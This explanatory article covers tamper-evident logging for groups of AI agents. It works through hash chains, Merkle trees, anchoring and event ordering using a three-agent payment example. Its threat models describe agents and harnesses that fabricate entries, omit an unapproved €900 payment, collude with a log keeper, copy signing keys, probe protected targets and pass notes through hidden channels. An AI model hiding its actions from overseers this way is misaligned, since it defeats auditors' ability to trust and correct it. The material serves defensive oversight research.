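# Tamper-evident action logs for groups of AI agents that may deceive

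## What a shared action log is and how it can be falsified

An action log is a record of what AI agents did, with one entry for each tool call, message, approval or delegation. An AI agent here is a language model that pursues a task by using software, for example to read files, query databases, send emails, make payments or hand parts of the work to other agents. Agents that work together often write to one shared log, and when something goes wrong, that log may be the only evidence of which agent did what. Its value as evidence then depends on whether any of the parties involved could have falsified it. Tamper-evident logging, a branch of computer security, lets a reader detect that someone has changed a record, although it does not prevent the change.

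A language model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, picks the tool calls out of that text, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model. The harness usually writes the log as well, so the same software carries out the actions and records them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and in one of these the framework also computes a checksum. A language model read the source code, which is a reason for some caution, but a model from another vendor re-judged every framework and also found none.

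The choice of what to record in such a log is partly open. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. They also point out that an entry can be nearly useless if it records a database call but neither the query nor the data returned, because a reader learns little more than that a call took place. With several agents, the links between actions matter too. If agent A asks agent B to do something, B calls an outside service, and the log holds only B's call, a reader can see that B made the call but not that A's request led to it.

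*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for action logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard. Each entry contains a unique number, the time, the agent's identity, the kind of action, its details, its outcome and a value that links the entry to the previous one. Another field names the component that wrote the entry. If that field is missing, readers are to assume that the agent wrote the entry about itself.

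European law will soon require logs of this general kind. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty from August 2026, the date still given in Sharif's draft, to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act) and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product (Annex I). Companies that deploy such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 12 does not say who must write the record, a gap that Zhao (2026) also stresses in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, so a log that the harness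 alone writes about itself would seem to comply.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

Nearly everything in this field relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function $h$, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. It is useful because nobody can feasibly find two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $h(x) = h(x')$ (Haber and Stornetta, 1991, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*). Anyone who kept a document's hash can therefore check later whether a document they are given is identical to the original, without having kept the original.

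A signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that data. It does not show whether the data is true or who had access to the key when it was used.

Put hashes into consecutive entries and they form a hash chain. In Sharif's format, entry $N$ contains

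$$\text{prev\_hash}(N) = \text{SHA-256}(\text{entry } N-1),$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and both sides first write the entry out in one agreed form. Change entry 4, and its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 5. A forger can repair entry 5, but that changes the hash of entry 5, so entry 6 needs repair as well, and so on to the end. The forger finishes with a chain in perfect order whose last hash differs from the old one. A reader who kept the old value will notice. If nobody kept it, the rewritten chain passes every check.

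### Three agents and eight entries

For example, a firm might have three agents settle a supplier's bill. Planner A divides up the work, coder B maintains the billing script, and payments agent C can move money. The firm, which runs the agents, is the operator. Each agent runs in its own harness, which has its own signing key. All tool calls go through a gateway, a server that passes them on to the file system, the test machine or the bank. The harnesses sign their entries and send them to a log keeper, a server that links them into one hash chain and shows the log to its readers. The readers are the firm's security team and an outside auditor. One afternoon's work produces eight entries.

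| Entry | Agent | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Delegation | Asks B to correct the script that adds up a supplier's invoices |
| 2 | B | Tool call | Reads the invoice folder |
| 3 | B | Tool call | Saves a new version of the script |
| 4 | B | Tool call | Runs the script's twelve tests; one fails |
| 5 | B | Message | Reports to A that the firm owes €4,200 |
| 6 | A | Approval | Authorises C to pay the supplier €4,200 |
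| 7 | C | Tool call | Pays the supplier €4,200 |
| 8 | C | Message | Reports to A that the payment went through |

Only the actions in entries 2, 3, 4 and 7 pass through the gateway. The delegation, the approval and the two messages go straight from one harness to another.

There are seven ways to falsify this log.

- Edit: someone changes an entry that is already in the log. In entry 4, "one fails" becomes "all pass", and A's approval looks better founded than it was.
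- Deletion: someone removes entry 4 altogether and renumbers the rest.
- Truncation: someone cuts off entries 7 and 8. What is left is genuine and looks like the log as it stood before C acted. The chain on its own gives no warning, since no surviving entry contains the hash of a missing one.
- Omission: C sends another €900 to an account that nobody approved, and no entry for it ever reaches the log. No hash is wrong and no number is missing.
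- Fabrication: A never approved anything, and someone writes entry 6 to cover the payment.
- Reordering: C paid first and A approved an hour later, but the log has the approval before the payment. Both entries describe real events.
- Equivocation: the log keeper shows the security team all eight entries and shows the auditor a version without entry 4. It has built a valid chain for each. Neither reader can find anything wrong until they compare.

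Dai and colleagues use "omission" for anything missing from a record, including entries deleted later. A narrower sense, covering only entries that were never recorded, is more useful here because such entries leave no trace. A deletion can be detected by a reader who kept an earlier hash, since that hash will no longer match the log.

### Integrity, completeness and the limits of a valid log

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the log keeper committed them. It has completeness if every action that should have an entry has one. Editing, deletion and truncation break integrity. Reordering committed entries does too, but entries that were committed in the wrong order keep their integrity and are still misleading. Omission breaks completeness. Fabrication strictly breaks neither, because a log can hold every real action, unchanged, plus an invented one. Financial auditors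 would say such a log fails on "occurrence", which means that the recorded events took place. Zhao cites an auditing standard that separates occurrence from completeness.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented case. A firm's document agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log, and every signature and hash in it verifies. The log contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway, which other people run, has a record of four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell from the valid signatures which of these happened, and Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that adding more signatures would not make it possible to tell.

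Dai and colleagues make the same point with real software. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28. This result was almost inevitable, since the harness computed the chain over whatever it wrote, but the experiment is a fair test of how much protection such a chain provides.

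Nobody planned the next fault, and I find no comparable excuse for it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. The harness had rejected those calls, so the records omitted attempted actions but no completed ones. Of 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing inside a record showed whether it was one of the misleading ones.

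"Tamper-evident" is therefore a weaker claim than "tamper-proof", which would mean that nobody can change the log at all. Cryptography cannot make a log tamper-proof, because anyone who controls a disk can wipe it. Preventing that takes write-once hardware or a paper printout. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even the highest level covers only entries that somebody has already made.

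### Where the methods come from

Haber and Stornetta studied how an inventor could prove the date of a digital document. A paper lab notebook does this tolerably well because its pages are sewn in and numbered, with no gaps, so a late insertion leaves traces. A digital file can be changed without leaving any. A time-stamping service could sign each document's hash together with the date, but people would have to trust the service not to collude with a client to issue a false date.

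Their answer was to make each certificate depend on the one before. For the $n$th request the service signs

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ \text{ID}_n,\ y_n;\ L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\ \text{ID}_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1})),$$

where $t_n$ is the time, $\text{ID}_n$ the client, $y_n$ the hash of the client's document and $L_n$ the link to the previous certificate. The service cannot date a document into the future, because it would need hashes that other clients have yet to send. Nor can it date one into the past, because the certificates from that time are already in clients' hands and contain no trace of the document. Haber and Stornetta concede one remaining attack: the service can prepare an entire false chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

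Publishing the hash where everyone sees the same value makes that attack much harder. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the current hash circled in the New York Times.

The same 1991 paper describes a scheme with no central service. The document's hash seeds a random-looking choice of $k$ other clients, who each sign the date. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all clients is dishonest, a forger must try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ documents to find one whose hash selects only accomplices. With half the clients dishonest and $k = 40$, that is roughly a trillion attempts.

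Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses a different danger, an attacker who seizes the machine that keeps the log. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the mechanism. The logging machine starts with a secret key $A_0$ that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key $A_j$ to compute an authentication code for entry $j$, a kind of checksum that nobody can produce without the key. It then derives the next key by hashing, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry $t$ finds $A_{t+1}$ but cannot feasibly reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, so the trusted machine will find the gap when the two machines are next in contact.

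The method does not protect entries written after the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey write that the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". They recommend sending entries to the trusted machine often, at least once or twice a minute if one expects a break-in every minute. Kelsey said more bluntly in a 2006 mailing-list message, which Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

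Deceptive agents may not meet that condition. Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that is honest until an attacker captures it, so the log has an honest period to protect. There is no honest period if an agent writes its own log and intends to deceive from the first entry.

### Four cases of who may be lying

A threat model is a list of the parties that may lie and the keys and components a reader can still rely on. There are four cases for the three agents, each worse than the last. "Lying" covers any false account, including one caused by a bug.

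Suppose one agent, B, lies by reporting €4,200 in entry 5 when the invoices total €3,100, while every harness, every signing key, the gateway and the log keeper still work as they should. The log is accurate evidence that B sent a false message, and a reader can expose the lie by checking the invoices that B read in entry 2, provided that the entry holds enough detail to identify them. This assumes that B cannot write to the log. Sharif allows agents to record their own actions at the two lowest of five trust levels, but warns that such an agent could omit or alter entries undetected. An agent with command-line access might also gain access to its harness's files or key, and then the harness is no longer trustworthy either.

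A harness can falsify its record because of a fault, an intruder, an agent that has taken control of it, or an operator who wants a cleaner record. If this happens to C's harness, C's key becomes worthless as evidence, because a signature shows only that the harness signed an entry, not that the event took place. The harness can leave out the €900 payment, invent a message, or submit its own entries in a false order, but it cannot sign as A or B or alter what the log keeper has already committed. The other two harnesses and their keys, the gateway and the log keeper remain trusted. The gateway matters most because it can serve as an independent recorder, a component outside the control of agent and harness that keeps its own account of the same actions. It would have a record of the €900 payment but not of any message, real or invented. If all three agents ran in a single harness, one fault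 could make all three keys worthless as evidence.

Some published threat models allow less than this. Zhao's proofs treat the agent and the team that runs it as one party that may omit actions but never records one it did not take. This assumption keeps the proofs short, but it is too optimistic for agents that may deceive. The fabricated sentences in the aider experiment show how easily it can be violated.

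In this case, the log keeper lies, but the harnesses, their signing keys and the gateway are still sound. The keeper cannot change the amount in entry 7 or make up an approval, because it would need C's or A's key. It can delete, truncate and reorder entries, refuse to store new ones, and show different histories to the security team and the auditor. Its own signature on the log is therefore no longer evidence of anything. Haber and Stornetta considered much the same adversary, a dishonest time-stamping service.

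C, its harness and the log keeper may collude to hide the €900. The harness writes no entry for the payment, and the keeper drops anything from A or B that mentions the money. A reader can then rely only on keys and components outside the group, which here are A's and B's harnesses and the gateway. Some protocols keep a shared log sound as long as dishonest participants stay below a fixed share of the total, but they protect only what participants submit, and nobody submitted an entry for the payment. If the gateway also colludes, the remaining trace of the €900 is the bank's statement, which none of them controls.

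## Building the log so that later changes show

To detect a rewritten chain, a reader needs something saved from before the change. Few readers will store a second copy of the log, but a single 32-byte hash is enough if the keeper builds the log so that the hash depends on every entry.

### Fixing the bytes of an entry

A hash function works on bytes, and the same entry can be written as different bytes. A program may write the amount of C's payment as 4200.0 or 4.2e3, and may put the agent's name before or after the amount. These versions mean the same thing but have different hashes. Without a fixed format, checks on an honestly kept log would raise false alarms, and a dishonest keeper could blame a real mismatch on formatting.

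Canonical serialisation solves this by allowing exactly one sequence of bytes for each entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. JSON, the usual text format for logs, fixes neither, so a log that uses it needs extra rules for both.

The designer also has to decide which bytes to hash. The hash should cover the harness's signature on the entry, which becomes important years later as signatures age. It doesn't have to cover the full details of the action. For example, an entry can hold a hash of the invoice data while the data itself is stored encrypted elsewhere.

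### From a chain to a tree

If $X_i$ is entry $i$ and $\parallel$ joins two strings, the classic hash chain has the form

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \parallel X_i),$$

as Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write it. A reader who stored $C_6$ can check entries 1 to 6 against it later.

No entry follows entry 8, so a reader can detect a change to it, or truncation of the log, only by having stored $C_8$. An operator that runs both the harnesses and the log holds every signing key, so it can rewrite the whole history from entry 1 and include invented entries.

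Checking a chain also requires long proofs. To show that $C_8$ covers entry 3, the keeper must hand over $C_2$ and every entry from 3 to 8. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes shorter proofs for readers who distrust the log's owner. The length of these proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

A Merkle tree makes such proofs possible. Each entry's hash is a leaf, each pair of neighbouring hashes goes through the hash function again to give a parent, and this continues until one value, the root, is left. The usual rules come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Its first specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), replace it but keep the same hashing:

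$$\text{MTH}(\{d\}) = H(\texttt{0x00} \parallel d), \qquad \text{MTH}(D_n) = H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel \text{MTH}(D[0{:}k]) \parallel \text{MTH}(D[k{:}n])).$$

Here MTH is the Merkle tree hash of a list, $D_n$ is a list of $n$ entries, and $k$ is the largest power of two smaller than $n$. The left subtree is therefore always full, and the remaining $n-k$ entries go in the right subtree.

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, a forger could join the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into one string and present that string as an entry. Its hash would equal the parent of the two real leaves. Doing the same for every pair would give a log of four meaningless entries the same root as a log of eight genuine ones.

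### Two proofs on eight entries

Numbered from 1, as in the table of the supplier's bill (Laurie and colleagues count from 0), the tree looks like this:

```
                    root8
               /             \
          h1-4                 h5-8
         /    \               /    \
      h1-2    h3-4         h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
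```

The auditor has a copy of entry 3, B's new version of the script, and knows the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the keeper sends three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{1-2}$ and $h_{5-8}$. The auditor computes

$$\begin{aligned}
h_3 &= H(\texttt{0x00} \parallel \text{entry } 3)\\
h_{3-4} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_3 \parallel h_4)\\
h_{1-4} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{1-2} \parallel h_{3-4})\\
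\text{root}_8 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{1-4} \parallel h_{5-8})
\end{aligned}$$

and compares the result with the known root. If B's script differs by one character, the results will not match. The auditor has learned nothing about the other seven entries except three hashes.

A consistency proof compares two states of the log. Say the auditor looked in after entry 6, when A had approved the payment and C had not yet made it, and kept that root. With six entries $k$ is 4, so the old tree joined $h_{1-4}$ directly to $h_{5-6}$. The keeper now sends $h_{5-6}$, $h_{7-8}$ and $h_{1-4}$, again three hashes, and the auditor computes both roots from them:

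$$\begin{aligned}
\text{root}_6 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{1-4} \parallel h_{5-6})\\
h_{5-8} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{5-6} \parallel h_{7-8})\\
\text{root}_8 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \parallel h_{1-4} \parallel h_{5-8})
\end{aligned}$$

Both have to match, the first with the root on file and the second with the current one.

Suppose the keeper changes entry 4 from "one fails" to "all pass" between the two visits. This changes $h_{1-4}$. If the keeper sends the old value, the auditor computes the wrong $\text{root}_8$, and if it sends the new one, the auditor computes the wrong $\text{root}_6$. To satisfy both equations, the keeper would need a collision in the hash function. The auditor can therefore detect that an earlier entry has changed without seeing any entries, but can't tell which one.

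### Uneven trees

Seven entries do not fill a tree of this kind. Under the Certificate Transparency rule, the seventh leaf moves up a level without a partner, and the number of entries alone determines the tree's shape. Some programs, including the prototype of Bindschaedler and colleagues, instead duplicate the last leaf to make the number of leaves even.

Duplicating the last leaf makes the root ambiguous. In the supplier example, entry 7 is the payment of €4,200. A tree over entries 1 to 7 with the last leaf doubled has the same root as a tree over eight entries in which the payment occurs twice, so nobody can tell from the root alone whether C paid once or twice. A signed statement of the log's size would settle it, and so would a check of the entries' sequence numbers, since a second payment would have its own number. The prototype's records contain such numbers, but its public commitments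 contain no count of entries. Its standard batch of 100 is not a power of two, so a verifier who checks only the tree faces the ambiguity in every batch. The Certificate Transparency rule avoids the problem without adding overhead.

### What the tree saves

A Merkle tree with a million entries has 20 levels, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. An inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a consistency proof needs at most 21. With a hash chain, a proof for a randomly chosen entry takes half a million hashes on average, and comparing two snapshots requires replaying every entry between them.

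Crosby and Wallach made the original measurements on a log of 80 million events, which they built by replaying four million system-log events from thirteen servers in their department twenty times. A proof for a random event took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain. Their proofs are longer than the arithmetic above suggests, partly because every node also held twenty bytes of search data. The log accepted 1,750 events per second on one processor core of the time, and 83 per cent of the work was signing. When they left the signing to other hardware, the rate rose to 10,500 events per second. The logger could produce 8,600 proofs per second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered over the disk.

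The one advantage of chains is that adding an entry takes less work. Crosby and Wallach call this fleeting, because a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident. If the keeper knows that no reader will check a certain root, it can tamper with whatever that root covers. A fair comparison therefore has to include the work of checking, which is greater for a chain.

They also extended the tree so that readers can search it without trusting the keeper. Each node can store a summary of everything below it, such as the largest payment, and the hashes cover the summaries too. When the auditor asks for all payments above €1,000, the keeper returns the matching entries plus a summary for each part of the tree it left out. If all those summaries are below €1,000, the answer includes every recorded payment above that amount. The same method lets the keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and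 prove that it deleted nothing else. In a test on the four-million-event log, the researchers kept only one server's events, under 2 per cent of the total, and could discard 95 per cent of the tree's nodes.

### Signed heads, key custody and anchors

The log keeper signs a tree head, which states the log's size and root at a given moment, because a root alone does not show who vouched for it or when. Anyone who holds the head can detect a change to entry 8, the last in the chain, because the root covers it. They can also detect missing entries at the end, because a log of six entries does not match a signed size of eight. If the keeper signs two heads that no consistency proof can connect, they are evidence of the keeper's misconduct that anyone with the public key can check.

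The keeper can still sign a new history and hope that no copy of the old head survives. It can also sign different heads for different readers, who can discover this only by comparing them. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever adds an entry to pass the resulting head to an auditor immediately. In the supplier example, A's harness would forward the head it received after entry 6. If an agent later took over that harness and conspired with the keeper to remove the approval, they would be too late, because the auditor would already have the head.

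The signing key should be on a machine where no agent can run code. An agent with command-line access can copy a key file and sign anything from then on. A security chip keeps the key from leaving the machine, although an intruder who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign.

Forward-secure keys, such as the self-replacing ones of Schneier and Kelsey, limit the damage of a key theft to later entries. If each entry has a separate code, a thief can still cut off the end of the log unnoticed, so later schemes combine all the codes into one running value that a shortened log will not match. These methods protect an honest keeper against a thief, but a keeper that was dishonest from the beginning will have kept copies of the old keys. Crosby and Wallach treat the keeper as untrusted throughout, which better suits agents that may deceive.

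Anchoring deals with the dishonest keeper by putting heads somewhere it cannot change them. Haber and Stornetta's followers used a newspaper. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements by the party on which the reader depends:

| Arrangement | The reader depends on |
|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator |
| Signed digests of the log | The holder of the signing key |
| A transparency log run by someone else | That log's operator |
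| A time-stamping authority | The authority |
| A public blockchain | The blockchain staying available |

They favour the blockchain because it is the only option that works when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand whom to trust. They concede that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have agreed on an auditor. The firm in the example has already chosen its auditor, so it could send them a signed head every few minutes and would have little use for a blockchain.

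Whichever anchor the firm uses, entries made since the last anchored head can still be changed. An operator who wants more time to alter the record can delay anchoring the next head, so someone has to check that the heads arrive on schedule.

### The Agent Flight Recorder experiment

The Agent Flight Recorder puts these parts together for AI agents in about 1,500 lines of Python. Each event has eight fields: what the model proposed to do, which safety rules the software checked, who approved the action, what actually ran, what changed, which documents and earlier results fed into the action, which code versions were in use, and which agent asked for it. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid logging it.

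A hash chain links the events. Every 100 events form a batch, or epoch, with a Merkle root $M_t$, and each epoch is linked to the one before:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1}).$$

Only $R_t$ and a pointer back to the previous value go onto the blockchain. If someone removes a whole epoch, the next pointer matches nothing. Each event's details are encrypted under a separate key, so an auditor who asks about three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. This protection fails if a court orders the operator to hand over the key from which an epoch's other keys derive.

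To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it in four ways at ten positions. Eight positions were spread across the interior of the log and two were at the end. They added the protective layers one at a time.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
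| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork (two histories) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without hashes the verifier detected nothing, and no configuration raised a false alarm.

The 90 per cent detection rate depends entirely on which positions were tested. The chain failed at one position in ten, the last event, as the theory predicts. Positions picked at random from 10,000 would almost never have included the last one, and the reported rate would have been close to 100 per cent. An attacker who wants to hide what an agent has just done will target the last event, where the chain's detection rate is zero.

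The 100 per cent figure needs a similar correction. The verifier caught the altered final event because its hash no longer matched the leaf that the recorder had fixed when it closed the epoch. This check works only if the attacker cannot also change the stored leaf. An intruder with full control of the machine could rebuild the chain, the tree and the local roots, and only an anchor or a copy kept elsewhere would then reveal the forgery. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees require a surviving anchor, an uncompromised outside watcher or verifier, or a copy of the log on another machine. Forks also require outside evidence, because both histories are valid in themselves and the verifier needs the anchored root to tell which came first. The experiment confirms that the program behaves as its design implies, but it does not measure how hard the log is to cheat, because no adversary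 was trying to.

The full system is fast enough to use, taking a median of 47.6 microseconds per event. The paper describes all of this as added time, but plain JSON logging took 20.3 microseconds, so the system added about 27. The slowest one per cent of events took around 30 milliseconds because the system signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch, which a production system could do in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. These measurements used a synthetic workload. In a check on five recorded runs of SWE-agent, with 38 events in total, the system added about 14 microseconds.

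To estimate the cost of anchoring, the researchers ran 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied the computing fees by assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on the main chain. At one event per second, this leaves up to 100 seconds of events unprotected. Epochs of ten events cut that to ten seconds but raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95. Prices will change, but the layer-2 option would still be cheap even if these estimates were ten times too low.

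The structured fields were also useful for searching the log, independent of the cryptography. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a lookup by field returned just that one. However, the researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, and a mature logging product would presumably have done better than a text search.

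They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an event before it enters an epoch, every check still succeeds. This design would miss C's unrecorded €900, just as a simple chain would, and finding it takes a different kind of evidence.

### A recorder on the user's own machine

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) considers people who run agents on private computers, with no company to keep a log. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and built a program, PunkGo, to provide it. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks their permissions and budget, can hold an action until a human approves it, and writes the entry into a Merkle tree using Certificate Transparency's hashing. PunkGo has no separate hash chain because the tree already fixes the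 order of entries.

Although Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, it is an ordinary program that runs on top of an operating system, not the core layer that controls all access to files and devices. The agent carries out each action and reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the form of the report but not its truth. An agent can therefore run one command, report a different one and still get a valid entry. Zhang acknowledges this, and also that the design offers no defence against anyone with administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the tree.

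In one test, Zhang altered the third of five stored events directly in the database, and the inclusion proof then failed against the original root. In another, an agent tried five times to change protected system targets, and PunkGo refused all five attempts but recorded none of them. An operator who suspects an agent of probing its limits would want to see those attempts more than anything else in the log. Zhang responds that every attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, but the pipeline as the paper describes it rejects a forbidden request before the step that deducts from the budget. Zhang mentions logging refusals as an option, and an operator would do well to turn it on.

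Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program managed about 400 actions per second, which is plenty for one person's agents. A proof at 10,000 entries was 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the program first loads every stored hash, and a test at 100,000 entries was impractical. Crosby and Wallach's figures from 2009 show that the tree itself does not cause this slowness.

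Some recorders do run inside the operating system's kernel. Ordinary system logs pass through a queue before they are protected, and an intruder can alter them there. According to *Faster Yet Safer*, *KennyLoggings* computes the integrity proof inside the kernel before the event enters the queue, so the computation must be very fast. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, continue this approach with small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. An agent cannot avoid such a recorder by not reporting to it, but the recorder captures only events such as a process opening a file or starting a program. It would record that B saved the script but not that A had asked for it. Zhang suggests using kernel traces to check what agents report, and this seems the better design for agents that may lie.

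### Renewing signatures as algorithms weaken

A dispute over a payment can arise years after the event, when the signatures in the log may be weaker evidence than they once were. By December 2026, AI companies had told the US government of discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. Three US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, which should also withstand quantum computers.

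Nobody has published the discoveries, so outsiders have had to infer which algorithms are at risk. In its advisory, the NSA asks operators to look for several types of signature, including P-256 and Ed25519, two popular schemes based on 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that such curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already left these curves out. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 in certificates that sign other certificates, while still accepting 2048-bit RSA, an older scheme. That supports Valsorda's conclusion, though it does not show how expensive an attack would be.

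ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, is the fairly clear choice for new signatures. The US standards agency NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Where ML-DSA is not yet possible, the advisory accepts 3072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 for now. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants systems that can change algorithms easily. Each log head should therefore record the algorithm used to sign it.

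Old signatures need different treatment. Someone who learns to compute private keys from P-256 public keys can sign a false approval in A's name and date it November 2026, but cannot place it under a root that an outsider already held before the attack became possible. The operator should therefore take the latest head now, check it against the entries and earlier heads, and sign the same size and root again with ML-DSA. An outside party should then time-stamp the new head, also with a strong algorithm, because the protection depends on the date. The operator should keep the old public keys and a record of who owned them.

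One new signature on the root is enough for a million entries, because the root commits to all of them. If the harnesses' own signatures were among the hashed bytes, the new signature preserves them too, by showing that they existed when only the rightful holder of each key could have made them. Once the old signature scheme is broken, renewal is too late for any head that no outsider holds, because genuine and forged signatures then look alike. The advisory lists only public-key methods, so the hashes are not in doubt at present. If SHA-256 weakened, the keeper would have to hash every entry again with a new function before SHA-256 was broken.

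Blockchain anchors have the same problem. The Flight Recorder identifies each recorder by its blockchain account, and Ethereum accounts sign with another 256-bit curve, the one Bitcoin uses. Garrett suspects this curve would be weak if Ed25519 is. If so, a forger could post anchors in a recorder's name. Epochs already anchored would keep their original anchors, because the system counts only the earliest anchor for each epoch, but later epochs would be open to dispute.

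Protecting the signing key also becomes harder. According to Garrett, most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA, so an operator may have to choose between a weaker key in a chip and a stronger one on disk. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, and would keep the weaker key in hardware as long as breaking it costs more than that. Nobody outside can yet say whether it does. The case for the chip is stronger when the harness shares a machine with an agent, because the agent may be able to read a key file on disk. RSA would be the safer of the two older options, as the advisory tolerates 2048-bit keys where older equipment requires them. It signs much more slowly than P-256, but this is acceptable for a log because one signed head can cover a whole batch of entries.

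## Establishing the order of events across agents

A log keeper records entries in the order they arrive, which can differ from the order in which the events happened. Suppose A approves the supplier's payment, submits an entry for the approval and then messages C. C pays and submits its own entry, which arrives first because A's connection is slow. The log now lists the payment before the approval, although nobody lied and every hash is correct. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes the same problem for a central scheduler that grants requests in order of arrival, because a request can arrive before an earlier one that prompted it.

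A hash chain or Merkle tree preserves the order in which entries arrived, even if the events happened in a different order. Sorting entries by their timestamps is no more reliable, since a harness's clock may be wrong and a harness that falsifies entries can record any time. Working out which events could have influenced which others gives a more reliable order.

### The happened-before relation

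Lamport defined this relation, written $a \to b$, without using clocks. It rests on three rules:

- If one agent did $a$ and later did $b$, then $a \to b$.
- If $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, then $a \to b$.
- If $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, then $a \to c$.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, so neither can have influenced the other. In the log of the supplier's bill, messages connect all eight entries in a single sequence, so only one order is possible. If B had run another test while C was paying, no message would have connected the test to the payment, and a log could correctly list them in either order. The rules also reveal a gap in the eight entries, which record A sending the approval but not C receiving it. To establish order, a log needs an entry for receiving each message as well as for sending it.

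The relation covers only messages recorded by the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. Agents have similar hidden channels. For instance, A could leave a note in a shared file, and C could read it without any message passing between them.

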